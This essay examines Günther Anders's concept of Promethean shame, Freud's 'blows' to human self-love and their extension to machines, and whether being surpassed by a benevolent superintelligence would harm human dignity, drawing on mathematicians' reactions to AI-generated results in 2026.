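# Promethean shame and the claim that being surpassed by AI harms human dignity

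## Being surpassed by one's own creations: the question and its terms

Promethean shame is the philosopher Günther Anders's name for the shame people feel at the superior quality of things they have made. He was using the term by 1942 and devoted an essay to it in a 1956 book. A newer claim, often confused with his idea, is that human dignity would suffer if humans permanently stopped being the most capable minds on Earth, even if the AI that overtook them treated them well. A recent case brings both to mind. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released more than 350 mathematical findings produced by its AI. Derek Thompson's *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, as saying, "Tuesday night, I cried and it woke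 up my daughter," and "They have annihilated my field of research."

### Günther Anders and his book of 1956

Anders (1902–1992) came to the subject through factories, television and the atomic bomb. He was born Günther Stern in Breslau, then in Germany and now Wrocław in Poland. He earned his doctorate in 1923 under Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience as people live through it), and also studied with Martin Heidegger. The Austrian science fund FWF, which funded work on his unpublished papers, also lists Ernst Cassirer among his teachers. In 1929 he married Hannah Arendt, a fellow student who later became a famous political thinker. They divorced in 1937.

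Günther Anders began using that surname, German for "different", while working as a journalist in Berlin. In 1933, after the Reichstag fire, he fled from the Nazis to Paris, and in 1936 he moved to the United States. There he lectured at the New School for Social Research in New York, but also worked in a factory and looked after props in Hollywood. He returned to Europe in 1950 and settled in Vienna, where he became a leading figure in the movement against nuclear weapons. He never held an academic post in Europe. Center Austria's *The Life and Work of Günther Anders* gives Auschwitz, Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the major turning points in his thinking.

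His main book, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, appeared in 1956. Its four essays look unrelated at first. They cover Promethean shame, radio and television, Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and, at length, people's blindness to the threat of nuclear annihilation. A second volume followed in 1980. English readers had only scattered pieces until 2025, when Christopher John Müller's translation of the 1956 volume came out as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. Anna Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, calls it the first full translation. She notes that "antiquatedness", though odd in English, would be closer to the German title, which also uses an old-fashioned word.

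Anders's concern with human dignity came partly from his father, the psychologist William Stern, now remembered mostly for his work on the intelligence quotient. Anders dedicated his own book to Stern, and the Anders scholar Jason Dawsey (2026) describes the dedication in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*. In it, Anders wrote that his father had "planted the notion of human dignity firmly and irremovably in his son". Half a century earlier, Stern had defended the idea of the person against psychologists who saw little value in it, and he had considered the reduction of people to things a scientific mistake. Anders thought the Nazi years had refuted that diagnosis, and he wrote that the trouble lay in the "way humans actually treat humans".

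In 1956 Anders was defending human dignity chiefly against people treating one another as things. That threat differs from a machine that outranks everybody, because people treated as things can complain about how others behave, while someone who merely meets a cleverer being may have no complaint. The machines around Anders were also very different from today's. Dawsey lists television in its infancy, the first computers, early automation and thermonuclear weapons. The question of a benevolent machine with a better mind than any human comes from elsewhere and needs some terms that Anders did not supply.

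### Superintelligence, and why the discussion assumes a benevolent one

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. An AI that outdoes an average person at everything does not qualify, because the comparison is with the best humans. "Nearly all" also excludes specialized systems such as AlphaGo, Google's program that could only play the board game Go. AlphaGo won four games out of five against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and according to Courthouse News a later version beat its predecessor 100 games to none.

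The AI systems of 2026 are far broader. In *Care for a little more AI?*, published five weeks before the October release, Duminil-Copin (2026) wrote that the leading models were without question "far better than I am in many mathematical tasks". He gave their encyclopedic knowledge of his field as an example, and admitted that he sometimes struggled to remember his own proofs. He was describing many tasks within one discipline, but a superintelligence would be as far ahead in law, engineering, history, military planning, philosophy and whatever intellectual work people turned to next.

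If such an AI existed, humans would lose the status of most capable mind, meaning their position as the most intellectually capable kind of being known on Earth. This status belongs to the species. Nearly everyone has grown up around people who were better than them at something they cared about, and most mathematicians have never been in the running for a Fields Medal. The loss would be new because no human could hold the top place. Lee described a small version of this when he retired from professional play in 2019, telling a Korean news agency, "I'm not at the top even if I become the number one." He could still hope to beat every human player, but he no longer thought that would make him the best.

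People have stronger reasons to fear a superintelligence than wounded pride. It might kill them, impoverish them, or take away their freedom. If an AI did any of that and also made people feel small, hardly anyone would rank the feeling among their main objections, and it would be hard to tell whether it was a valid objection at all. The discussion therefore assumes a benevolent superintelligence, meaning one that reliably acts for the good of humans, so that the feeling can be considered separately from these other harms. This assumption doesn't require believing that such an AI is likely or that anyone knows how to build one.

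It is better to define an AI's benevolence by how it acts, and to measure it by goods that hardly anyone disputes, such as health, safety and material comfort. If acting for the good of humans also included never harming their dignity, then a benevolent superintelligence would by definition be unable to harm it. The narrower definition leaves open whether the mere existence of a superior mind would harm human dignity, however well it behaved.

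A superintelligence could also be benevolent without being in charge. It might only answer people's questions, or it might run the world on humanity's behalf. In both cases humans would no longer be the most capable minds, but they would lose control of their affairs only in the second. Someone could therefore object to being ruled by an AI, even a kind one, without minding that it is better at mathematics.

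### Feeling diminished, being harmed and being wronged

When someone says that AI will diminish human beings, the sentence can carry any of these claims:

- People will feel diminished. This is a prediction about psychology, and interviews, surveys and experiments can test it.
- The change will harm people. Their lives will go worse than they would otherwise have gone, whether or not they notice.
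- Somebody will wrong people. Some person, company or government will have failed to give them what it owed them.

Harms and wrongs can occur separately. Suppose a newcomer opens a shop across the road from a village baker, bakes better bread and takes half the customers. The old baker is worse off, perhaps ruined, but has no grievance, because the newcomer never owed anyone a monopoly. Now suppose the newcomer's bread is no better, but the newcomer tells everyone that the old shop has rats. Nobody believes the lie, so the old baker loses nothing but still has a legitimate grievance.

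In either story, the baker's feelings might not match the damage done. A proud baker might lose sleep over a rumour that did no harm, and an easygoing one might stay cheerful through bankruptcy.

Feeling bad is itself one way of being worse off. If a superintelligence left a billion people miserable about their place in the world, that would be a large harm. Both sides can accept this. But a change of attitude would remove this harm, which is a good reason to help people change their attitude. Those who say that human dignity is at risk mean a harm that would remain even for a person who felt fine.

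Duminil-Copin's two sentences from October touch on all of this. His tears express a feeling. The annihilation of his field, if that description is right, is a harm, and one that would affect other people too. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reports his warning that the release could disrupt research and discourage young scholars. He also says that "they", the company, did it, which at least hints at an accusation.

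Other mathematicians make the accusation openly. In late September an advisory group of senior mathematicians, including three Fields medallists, asked the leading AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on their proprietary models and to responsibly release the results they already had. The request concerns what the companies owe mathematicians, and someone could support it without feeling at all diminished. Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a mathematics blog post that sorts colleagues' reactions by the stages of grief, discusses the request. It also describes a doctoral student who was stuck on a step in a proof. ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt, and the student wondered what the point of it all was. Nobody had treated the student badly, and the research had presumably advanced, so if the student was harmed, the harm was not to the research.

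The blog's writer, for comparison, reports waking up every morning excited about the future of mathematics, even though AI has affected the writer's own work. The previous post, from early September, is titled "FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it" (FLT is Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic is another AI company). Duminil-Copin himself had granted matter-of-factly in August that the models were better than he was at many things, though he doubted that mathematicians should welcome a flood of AI proofs. A person can know that a machine has outdone them without feeling diminished, at least for now.

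Thompson attributes the weeping to bruised egos and a sense of lost status, but also to wasted years, worry about the future and "the indignation of feeling cheated and mistreated", a list that spans all the claims. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University who had also cried, told Thompson that unsympathetic outsiders see mathematicians as a guild defending its privileges, and say that the same thing has happened to other trades and mathematicians should put up with it. People who respond this way accept the harm, and if anything insist on it, since the other trades really did suffer, but they deny that mathematicians have a grievance.

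Strogatz also described a loss that has little to do with rank. Archimedes, writing to a fellow mathematician more than two thousand years ago, expected later discoverers to add to his theorems, and Strogatz feels that the letter was addressed to people like himself. He grieves for the end of this conversation between generations of human beings. The distinction between such a loss and a loss of rank matters for the dignity claim, because around the time that machines overtake them, people may also lose jobs, the point of long training, or the company of others who share their work. A benevolent superintelligence could make up for some of these losses, and others might be beyond repair. But showing that they are real does not by itself show that losing the top place is a harm.

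### The central dispute

Thompson went into the conversation with Strogatz wanting to know whether the mathematicians' grief was an ordinary bruised ego or "something stranger and more profound". The dispute over dignity raises the same question about humanity as a whole. Some hold that people would have good reason to regard their self-respect as injured if they permanently lost their status as the most capable minds, however well the superintelligence treated them. On this view, a person who didn't feel humiliated would be missing something. The view doesn't require blaming anyone, though one can add that those who built the AI would be at fault. Others reply that a person's worth never depended on outranking every other being. They see the humiliation as a bias left over from the human concern with status, which would hurt just as much if nothing of value were at stake. The two sides could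 agree about how people will feel and still disagree about whether dignity involves a comparison with other beings, and whether feeling humiliated is evidence of a real loss.

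## Promethean shame as Günther Anders described it

In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen*, Anders (1956) begins his essay on Promethean shame with entries from a diary he kept in California. On 11 March 1942 he toured a new exhibition of technology with a companion he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He also kept his hands behind his back. Anders soon gave up on the exhibits and watched T., who seemed ashamed of his hands, as if they were too heavy, clumsy and outdated to bring among such superior machines. T. did not talk again until long after they had left.

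Anders wrote in the diary that he thought he had found a reason for shame that did not exist in the past. T. had behaved in front of the machines as his ancestors might have behaved in front of their betters, although a machine has no title or family. Anders's explanation is that T. was ashamed of having been born rather than made. Engineers had calculated the machines down to the last part, while T. owed his existence to the ancient and haphazard process of conception and birth. Because he was ashamed of this origin, he was also ashamed of himself as its result.

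Part of this idea predates the exhibition. Traverso's *Auschwitz and Hiroshima* (2024) finds a "shame of origin" in a text from before Anders's exile, where the shame comes from discovering that one did not bring oneself into existence. The exhibition added a comparison with an object that somebody had made on purpose.

### How Prometheus lost his pride

In Greek myth, the Titan Prometheus steals fire from the gods for humans, and Zeus punishes him. Writers from Goethe to Sartre had used Prometheus as a symbol of humanity, and Anders distinguished two attitudes associated with that symbol. Promethean defiance is the refusal to owe anything to anyone else, even one's own existence. Promethean pride is the conviction that one owes everything, including oneself, to oneself alone. Anders thought both were typical of the nineteenth-century self-made man.

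Anders explains the change by saying that Prometheus won too completely. Once people had filled the world with excellent products, they began to compare themselves with those products and found themselves inferior. "Who am I, anyway?" asks the Prometheus of today, whom Anders calls the court dwarf of his own collection of machines. He still wants to be self-made, but now because he cannot bear that nobody manufactured him, whereas the old Prometheus could not bear to owe his existence to God or nature. The modern Prometheus asks why he should honour himself, just as Goethe's Prometheus asks why he should honour Zeus.

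Three days after the exhibition, Anders compared Promethean shame to what Augustine had condemned as idolatry, the worship of a created thing in place of its creator. People who feel Promethean shame also rank a made thing above its maker, but they are the makers themselves, so they give away their own honour.

When Anders read the diary entries to other people, one objection was that he had rediscovered the reduction of people to things, which critics of industrial society had complained about for generations. He replied that T. had the opposite complaint, because T. was ashamed of not being a thing. In Anders's metaphor, T. had deserted to the machines' camp and adopted their standards and even their feelings. Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) reprints paragraphs in which the writer Nicholas Carr quotes the English version of the line that such a person despises himself "in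 the same way that things would despise him if they could".

### A body that nobody can redesign

The essay describes two main ways people feel inferior to their products. The more important concerns the body's resistance to change. Anders cites an American air force instructor who taught cadets that the human being, as nature had produced it, was a "faulty construction". The instructor may have been joking, but only someone who already thinks of people as equipment can find fault with their construction, since nobody constructed them.

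Anders agrees that people are indisputably weaker, slower and less precise than their machines, and that their thinking compares badly with that of computing machines. But he believes the instructor's joke was more specifically about the pilot as a component that fits badly into the aircraft.

Anders has the instructor argue that things are free and that the human being is the fixed part that holds them back. This reverses an answer one could give, that things are rigid while people are alive and adaptable, and that human dignity lies in this freedom. Engineers rebuild the world of products every day, but the body of a rocket builder hardly differs from that of a cave dweller. The modern Icarus falls because his body gives out while his wings are still sound, whereas the Icarus of the myth falls because the wax on his wings melts.

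Anders calls the attempted remedy "human engineering", using the English term. Trainers build a low-pressure chamber to prepare pilots for low pressure, a freezing installation for cold, and a centrifuge for rapid turns. They find the limit of what the body can bear, have the trainee practise there until it becomes a habit, and then move the limit a little further out. Anders compares these trials to the painful rites by which some societies admit the young to adulthood, except that here machines take the place of the adults. He also finds the trainee's attitude paradoxical, because it takes arrogance to remake a human being, yet the trainee does it out of humility, to serve a device.

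### A life without spare parts

The other inferiority is that people die and nobody can replace them. A light bulb burns out too, but another bulb of the same model carries on in its place. Anders calls this "industrial reincarnation". He illustrates it with the Nazi book burnings of 1933, which destroyed thousands of pages but not a single text, because other copies existed. A person is more like a scroll in the library of Alexandria, which had no other copy when the library burned.

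Anders's example is a dying man he visited in a California hospital. Anders asked how he was, and the man answered that there wasn't much to any of us. "Can they preserve us?" he asked, meaning could the doctors preserve people as one preserves fruit. Anders said no. The man added that they had no "spare men" either, although there were spares for everything else, and asked, "Isn't it a shame?"

Anders grants that employers and armies replace people all the time, but says this is true only from the institution's point of view. Someone else can take over my job and say "I" in the same tone of voice, but the word will refer to them, not to me. The patient experienced this irreplaceability, which humanists had always treasured, as a defect. Anders calls the condition the "malaise of uniqueness".

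Anders thought that the modern mania for photographs came partly from people's wish to escape being unique by having copies of themselves. He thought people worship film stars because stars come closest to existing as mass products. A star appears in thousands of copies, which stay young and remain after the star dies. But photographs never quite satisfy this wish, because a photograph is only a picture of a person, whereas a second light bulb is a real light bulb. Anders admits that it would be an exaggeration to say that everyone wants to be a mass product. People want to escape being unique the way they want to escape dying, without any clear idea of what living for millions of years would be like.

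### General MacArthur and the electronic brain

Most of the people in the essay are anonymous, but Anders also included one case from public history. At the beginning of the Korean War, General Douglas MacArthur proposed measures that might have started a third world war. According to Anders, MacArthur's superiors then took the decision away from him and gave it to an "electric brain". They gave the computer economic data about the United States and its enemy. They could enter deaths and ruined countries only as profits or losses, and had no way to enter whether the war would be just. After a few seconds, the machine calculated that the war would be bad business. MacArthur's military career was over, and he later became the head of a company that made office machines. Anders suggests that he took the job to get revenge by giving orders to machines.

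Anders says the answer was more humane than the general's plan and perhaps saved a great many lives. He nevertheless calls the episode the most momentous defeat humanity had ever inflicted on itself. He thinks people degraded themselves by putting a question about their own survival to a thing and waiting for its ruling, whatever the ruling was.

The story is doubtful as history. Anders warns that the revenge motive may be "philosophy fiction", but he describes the computer with no such warning and no source. President Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after the general had publicly opposed the policy of keeping the war limited, which explains the dismissal without a computer. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, a commentary on the new translation, retells the episode without questioning it.

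The story of the general and the computer works better as a thought experiment, and it is the part of the essay closest to the case of a benevolent superintelligence. The machine gives the better advice and people live because of it, but Anders still objects because people gave up their responsibility. He would presumably not have objected to a general who used the computer to check his sums and then decided for himself.

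### Why people are ashamed of what they cannot help

Near the end of the essay, Anders sets out a general theory of shame. His main example is a man with a hunched back who would like to say that the hump is merely something he has. But people also are their bodies, so he is the man with the hump, and he can neither identify with that man nor deny being him. He also shares the general opinion of how a human body ought to look, so he joins in condemning himself. A moralist will tell him that he needn't be ashamed because he can't help it. He has told himself this all his life, but it doesn't work, because he is ashamed precisely of being unable to help it.

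Anders sees shame as a failure to identify with what one inescapably is. People claim to be free and to be nobody but themselves, then run into something they never chose that came with their existence, such as a body, a sex or a birth. Anders calls this the "It", as opposed to the "I". He applies the theory to misdeeds too, saying that wrongdoers are ashamed of being the person who did the deed, and that falsely accused people also feel ashamed.

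The opposite conflict can also cause shame. A stranger asks a small child its name, and the child hides in its mother's skirts. Until then the child had simply been part of the family, but now it has to step forward as a separate person, and it isn't ready. Anders thinks this shame at being an "I" is the more basic kind, and that speakers facing a crowd and foreigners in a strange town feel it too.

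Promethean shame in its full form resembles a child's shame. New workers on an assembly line have to concentrate hard to make their movements automatic. Violinists also practise until their movements are automatic, but they make the violin an extension of their bodies, whereas the worker has to become an extension of the machine. While everything runs smoothly, the worker is hardly aware of being a separate person. When the worker's hand misses its grip and the belt moves on, that awareness suddenly returns, and the worker feels clumsy, has no place in the process and wants to disappear.

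Commentators often use Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times* to explain Promethean shame. Political Theology Network, for example, introduces the idea with Chaplin's worker, who cannot keep up with the belt and falls into the machinery. Anders himself considered the film out of date because he thought the modern worker is horrified at still being a person. Chaplin's worker is instead horrified at having become part of the line, and goes on jerking like a machine after leaving it.

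Anders concedes that T.'s behaviour at the exhibition may have seemed like shame only in a figurative sense, since T. was only a visitor comparing himself with the machines. He bases his argument that the shame is real on people who work with machines and fail.

### The Promethean gap, and why the shame is a mistake

The Promethean gap is a wider idea than Promethean shame. Anders uses the term for the distance between what people can produce and what they can imagine, feel or answer for. People can build a hydrogen bomb without being able to picture what it would do, and kill hundreds of thousands from the air without being able to mourn that many. Anders tells of an American bomber pilot who helped to devastate cities without reflecting on it, then tried after the war to grasp what he had done. The pilot could not, and withdrew to a monastery, and a year later the newspapers quoted him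 as saying, "I still don't get it."

Dawsey lists the gaps that Anders distinguishes: between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, between knowledge and conscience, and between the manufactured device and the human body. In each, one human capacity has outpaced another. Marx had described ideas lagging behind economic change, which Anders regarded as only one example of such a gap among many.

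Promethean shame belongs to the last gap on the list, because the body changes least. The shame is a feeling, but the gap is a fact about human capacities, and a person can live with it and feel nothing. The pilot felt too little about what he had done, while T. felt a great deal about something that was not his fault.

Anders also rejects the judgement about the gap on which the shame rests. If a runner falls behind a car, one can say that the runner is too slow, or that nobody should have expected a person to keep up. The ashamed person takes the first view, and Anders leans towards the second. He refuses to treat the pace of production as a model for everything else, and he thinks products may be changing too fast for anyone and driving people into a "collectively pathological" condition. Someone who is ashamed that their body is not a machine accepts the machine as the standard for a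 human being, which Anders regards as the same kind of mistake as idolatry.

He therefore does not argue that humans must remain superior to what they make. He takes for granted that the things they make surpass them in strength, speed, precision and calculation. He also says that no position is further from his own than that of a "metaphysical conservative", who thinks that human nature is good because it is as it is. He remarks that nature itself seems to favor mutations, and that even if species had never changed, that would not show whether they should. He objects to human engineering because people alter themselves for the sake of their devices, and so give up being their own measure and lose some of their freedom.

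Commentators on the new translation agree that Anders was not defending a natural order. RealClearBooks' *The Best Books of 2025* (2025) calls him "no nostalgist". In another essay from the same symposium, Political Theology Network describes his early theory that humans are unfinished creatures with no fixed place in the world. In a myth he invented, the gods add humans, kneaded but not baked, to a creation that is already complete, so humans start out superfluous and have no privileged position to lose.

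A believer in the dignity claim could still quote a few passages in its support. Anders says that people owe themselves the honour they give to machines, and that humanity had never sunk so low as when it consulted the electronic brain. He sounds as if he is defending humanity's rank, but in both passages he is criticizing something people do, such as bowing to a thing or handing it a decision. He does not say in either that the mere existence of a better machine degrades anyone.

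Anders welcomes one kind of shame, which is shame about Promethean shame. In a note he says that whoever realises that they may owe their life to a computer's "no" will want to sink into the ground, and that this shame is perhaps the first corrective to Promethean shame. The corrective requires a person to be ashamed of having bowed to the machine, whereas someone in T.'s state is only ashamed of not being one. Ursitti (2021), in *Promethean Shame as the Hidden Instrumentum Redemptionis Humanae*, goes further and, as the title indicates, treats Promethean shame itself as a hidden means of human redemption.

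### Pride, onlookers and envy

Anders rejects the obvious objection that people should be proud of machines because they made them, since most people did not. He allows that a small minority of researchers, inventors and experts might be entitled to say "we" made them. The other 99 per cent had no part in it, and even factory workers contribute such small fragments that they can find no trace of themselves in the finished product. Most people meet products in shops, and he sees a shopping street as a permanent exhibition of what one does not own. He says that no one has ever met the kind of clown who would see a computer for the first time and cry out that we must be great fellows to have built it.

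Anders moves too quickly here, because people are often proud of things they had no hand in, such as the victories of a football team. Thirteen years after his book appeared, crowds around the world cheered the Moon landing, though hardly anyone in them had helped to build the rocket. Anders could reply that they were cheering astronauts and engineers, whose courage and skill they could recognise as human. That reply would leave him with a narrower but more believable claim, that shame is most likely where a machine's achievement no longer looks like anybody's achievement.

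Anders thought the most radical objection was that shame needs an onlooker, since people are ashamed in front of someone and machines have no eyes. He agrees that shame needs an onlooker, but replies that people feel looked at by things before they have any theory about it. Everyone understands poets who write of the moon gazing down, and people find it oddly eerie to tell themselves that the chair, the table and the mirror have never seen them. Because people feel ashamed before a superior machine, they feel seen by it, and they do not reason that it is blind and that they can relax.

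Anders's observation about the chair is a good one, but it doesn't fully make his case, because few people feel ashamed in front of a chair. He gives a better answer in a note, where he says that the authority before whom one is ashamed is often oneself. The man with the hump can feel ashamed alone because he accepts the standard he fails to meet. In the same way, the worker who misses the grip can feel contempt for himself, even though the machine can't. Political Theology Network considers Promethean shame historically new because one can feel it unseen by any human or god, but people have always been able to feel ashamed in private. If anything is new, it is that the standard comes from a machine.

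What Anders calls shame may also be envy. The patient in the hospital wanted what light bulbs have, and his closing remark, "Isn't it a shame?", is weak evidence that he was ashamed, because in ordinary English it means "What a pity". Anders had lived in America for years and must have known this, but he introduces the story as proof that he means the real emotion. The MacArthur in Anders's account also seems more resentful than ashamed. He wants to humiliate the machines in return, and humiliation differs from shame in ways that matter later in this report.

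T.'s behaviour is better evidence that the feeling is shame. Envious people tend to stare at what they want and find fault with it, while T. looked away and hid his hands. The theory of shame also supports the distinction, because envy concerns what someone else has, while shame concerns what one is. A person can get over envy by acquiring the same thing or ceasing to want it, but the worker on the line does not want anything the machine has. The two feelings probably occur together, and Anders needs only some of his cases to be shame.

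### How much the examples prove

Anders offers few cases: a silent visitor, an instructor's joke, a dying man, a general and an unnamed worker. Some of his supporting material is even weaker. He takes nail varnish as evidence that women are ashamed of any part of their bodies that doesn't look manufactured, though people painted their nails thousands of years before there were factories. He interprets jazz as a ritual in which dancers turn themselves into machines.

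Anders admits in his introduction that he exaggerates, and defends this as a method. He argues that some things are invisible without enlargement, which is why people use microscopes and telescopes. He adds that the changes he describes are half finished, so an exact picture of them would show nothing recognisable. A scientist can check what one microscope shows with another instrument, but Anders offers no comparable way to check his exaggerations.

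Anders also makes his claim very hard to refute. He treats silence as a sign of shame and brazenness as a way of hiding it, like wearing a torn dress with such assurance that nobody mentions the tear. In the last sentence of the essay, he says that people who deny Promethean shame do so because admitting it would make them blush.

A few well-described cases can still show that a feeling is possible and what it is like, and many readers will recognise the moment when the belt moves on. They cannot show how common the feeling is, and Anders's statement that this shame breaks out thousands of times a day is not based on any count. Later experiments on how people react to machines that outdo them are a better guide to its frequency. The underlying attitude does have some independent support. *The Promethean Gap*, an article that draws on Anders, finds people across the political spectrum of modernist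 art abasing themselves before the machine and aspiring to be like it. Its examples are Filippo Tommaso Marinetti and Dziga Vertov, who were on opposite political sides. Unlike T., however, these artists celebrated the machine in public.

### Machines or capitalism

Dawsey, who admires Anders, has a political objection. Anders presented Promethean shame as an extension of the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács's theory of how people come to resemble things. But in Dawsey's reading, Anders blames mechanisation instead of capitalism. Dawsey asks what became of competition, profit and the way capital shapes technology to its needs in this account. He also asks who would resist the rule of machines if everyone suffers from the same gap regardless of class.

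Anders answered the first part. Writing during the Cold War, he thought that Detroit and Beijing, or Wuppertal and Stalingrad, were in the same position. If workers under communism stood at the same conveyor belts and felt the same shame, private ownership could not be the cause. He also took commerce into account. His shopping street full of unaffordable goods is a scene from capitalism, and the electronic brain he describes counts the dead as business losses.

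Dawsey's criticism still weakens the example on which Anders relies most. A manager sets the conveyor belt's speed, to raise profits in Detroit or to meet a production target in Stalingrad, and could choose a slower speed. Anders writes throughout as if the machine made the demands, so he never considers that workers might be angry with the manager instead of ashamed of their hands. It would even suit the manager if they blamed themselves. But nobody employed T. at the exhibition or timed his movements, and the machines would have been just as impressive under different ownership. The criticism therefore shows that some of what looks like Promethean shame results from how people treat one another, but leaves open whether some of it comes from the machines alone.

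### Machines that outdo people at thinking

Recent commentators mostly assume that the essay applies to AI. Carr, in paragraphs reprinted by Desperado Philosophy, quotes a sentence about a person who sees a computer at work for the first time and feels uneasy in their own skin, because the machine "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". Carr considers it one of the more perceptive descriptions of how people confront generative AI. RealClearBooks recommends the concept of Promethean shame for the AI debate. Political Theology Network says that people faced with ChatGPT, or even a spell checker, go blank and defer almost automatically to what they assume is faster and more accurate. Dawsey is more reserved, and asks whether technologies like AI so outpace people's moral and imaginative capacities that people become obsolete.

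In some respects AI fits Anders's account better than the products he wrote about. A company can run thousands of copies of the same language model, restore it from a backup and replace it with an improved version a few months later. The dying man in California, who wanted spare copies of himself, would have had more reason to compare himself with such a program than with a light bulb. People also work with AI and talk to it, whereas T. only looked at machines. Müller's *Prometheanism* (2016), which contains an earlier English translation of the essay, applies Anders to increasingly "smart" machines and stresses the feelings of curtailment, obsolescence and solitude that arise when people interact with them. Anders also thought the shame was most real during such interaction.

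Other parts of Anders's account fit AI less well. T. admired machines because engineers had calculated every part of them, but developers train a language model on huge amounts of data rather than working out its inner details by hand. A chatbot can also comment on a person's work, which weakens the objection that machines are no audience, though it is as likely to flatter as to disparage. RealClearBooks connects this flattery with Anders's idea of "cozification", in which something deeply alien presents itself as familiar. Constant praise from a machine puts a worker in a different position from that of someone who falls behind a conveyor belt.

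The biggest difficulty is with Anders's claim that the shame is a mistake. He could call it one because the ashamed person was judging themselves by a standard taken from machines. Nobody before the machine age thought less of human beings because they could not survive in a centrifuge or because there were no spare copies of them. But people prized insight, proof and good judgement long before there were computers, and many philosophers have regarded reason as what makes humans special. A mathematician who grieves because an AI has proved the theorem first is applying a standard that mathematicians set for themselves.

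Anders could answer that something foreign has crept in here too. In the MacArthur story, people dropped the questions that the computer could not calculate and behaved as if only the others mattered. Someone who values mathematics only for the number of theorems proved may likewise have left out understanding or the company of other mathematicians, which a person can still have after a machine has found the proof. This is a fair warning about how people measure thinking, but it depends on the machine leaving out something important, as the electronic brain left out justice. A superintelligence would also be better than people at weighing justice, and probably at explaining the theorem. If people felt ashamed in front of it, Anders's reason for calling their shame a mistake would no longer be enough. One would have to ask whether a person's worth depends on being good at thinking, and his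 essay on machines and clumsy hands does not settle that.

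## Freud's three blows to human self-love and the proposed fourth

People often describe a machine that outthinks humans as the latest in a series of demotions for humanity. The series goes back to Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis. Freud (1917) claimed in *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, also known in English as *A Difficulty in the Path of Psycho-Analysis*, that scientific research had badly wounded "mankind's self-love" three times. He wrote the essay to explain why so many people disliked his theory.

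Freud thought that a child starts life with its whole capacity for love directed at itself. Much of this love later goes to other people, but some always stays with the self, and he called this remaining self-love narcissism, after the youth in Greek myth who fell in love with his own reflection. He then applied the idea to humanity, with very little argument. A blow to self-love, in his sense, happens when science takes away a belief that gave people a flattering picture of themselves.

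The cosmological blow came from Copernicus. People had believed that the Earth stood still at the centre of the universe, and they took this position as a sign of the Earth's dominance. Freud knew that Aristarchus of Samos had said in the third century BC that the Earth moved around the sun, but he dated the blow to when the idea won general recognition, so the hurt came from learning that the Earth moved.

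Freud attributes the biological blow to Darwin. In his account, humans had come to dominate the other animals and, not content with that, imagined a gulf between animals and themselves. They denied that animals could reason and claimed immortal souls and a divine origin for themselves. Darwin undermined this separation by showing that humans descend from animals. Freud remarks that young children see no such gulf, and that peoples who trace their descent to an animal ancestor find nothing repugnant in the idea, so the conceit that Darwin injured is apparently learned.

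Freud considered the psychological blow, which came from his own psychoanalysis, the most painful. He argued that much of mental life is unconscious and that "the Ego is not master in its own house", which contradicts people's belief that they know what goes on in their minds and can control it.

Freud treats each lost belief as a mistake, calling it an illusion or a presumption. His three blows therefore cause felt humiliation, the painful experience of being lowered in one's own or others' eyes, but they take away nothing people really had.

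Behrens Science Museum's *The Fourth Humiliation* (2026), a blog post from a group that hopes to build a museum of science and scepticism, notes that Freud's theory also ranked him with Copernicus and Darwin and explained away his critics. If people reject psychoanalysis because it hurts, nobody has to consider whether it is wrong. Anders protected his idea of Promethean shame from criticism in much the same way when he wrote that people deny the shame to avoid blushing.

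### How machines joined the list

The idea that machines might injure human pride is older than Freud's list. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, under the name Cellarius. It offered thoughts that might "humble our pride". Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, in which the watch had evolved from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that this kingdom was developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people were giving it self-regulating powers that would one day do for machines what intellect had done for humans. People were creating their own successors, he wrote, and would eventually find themselves the inferior race, in self-control as well as in power.

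Butler expected the machines to rule kindly. Humans would be to them what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably be better off than in their present wild state. His machines would be kind because they needed people to feed, repair and reproduce them, whereas a benevolent superintelligence would be kind whether or not it needed them. Butler ended by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine. He said that any objection that this was impossible only proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

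The letter is satirical, and it is hard to tell how much of it he meant. He did see that people were bringing about their own demotion and might still stop. But his complaint at the end is about servitude, and he does not say what, if anything, would be wrong with being inferior if people remained free.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, thought that machines could humble people even while people controlled them. In *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a talk on BBC radio, he imagined that people kept thinking machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He added that pigs or rats might in theory overtake humans too, but that people no longer worry about this because they have lived with these animals for so long without seeing them become much more intelligent.

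In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing discussed what he called the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which is that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should believe them impossible. He wrote that people like to think humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like this superiority to be necessary, because then humans could never lose their "commanding position". He expected intellectuals to feel this most strongly, since they value thinking more than others do. He didn't consider the argument worth refuting and recommended consolation, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. That is a fair answer to people who conclude that machines can't think because they wish it were so, but not to someone who accepts that machines can think and is sorry about it.

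Bruce Mazlish, a historian at MIT, explicitly added machines to Freud's series in a 1967 article and then in a 1993 book, *The Fourth Discontinuity*. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, Mazlish held that people had wrongly imagined a break between themselves and the universe, the animals and their own unconscious minds. The fourth break was between people and their machines, which Mazlish thought differed only in degree, and he expected people to stop believing in it soon as well. Kirkus Reviews called the book interesting but finally unconvincing. Even if Mazlish was right, people can be akin to machines and still be far superior to them, just as people accepted their kinship with apes without any ape overtaking them.

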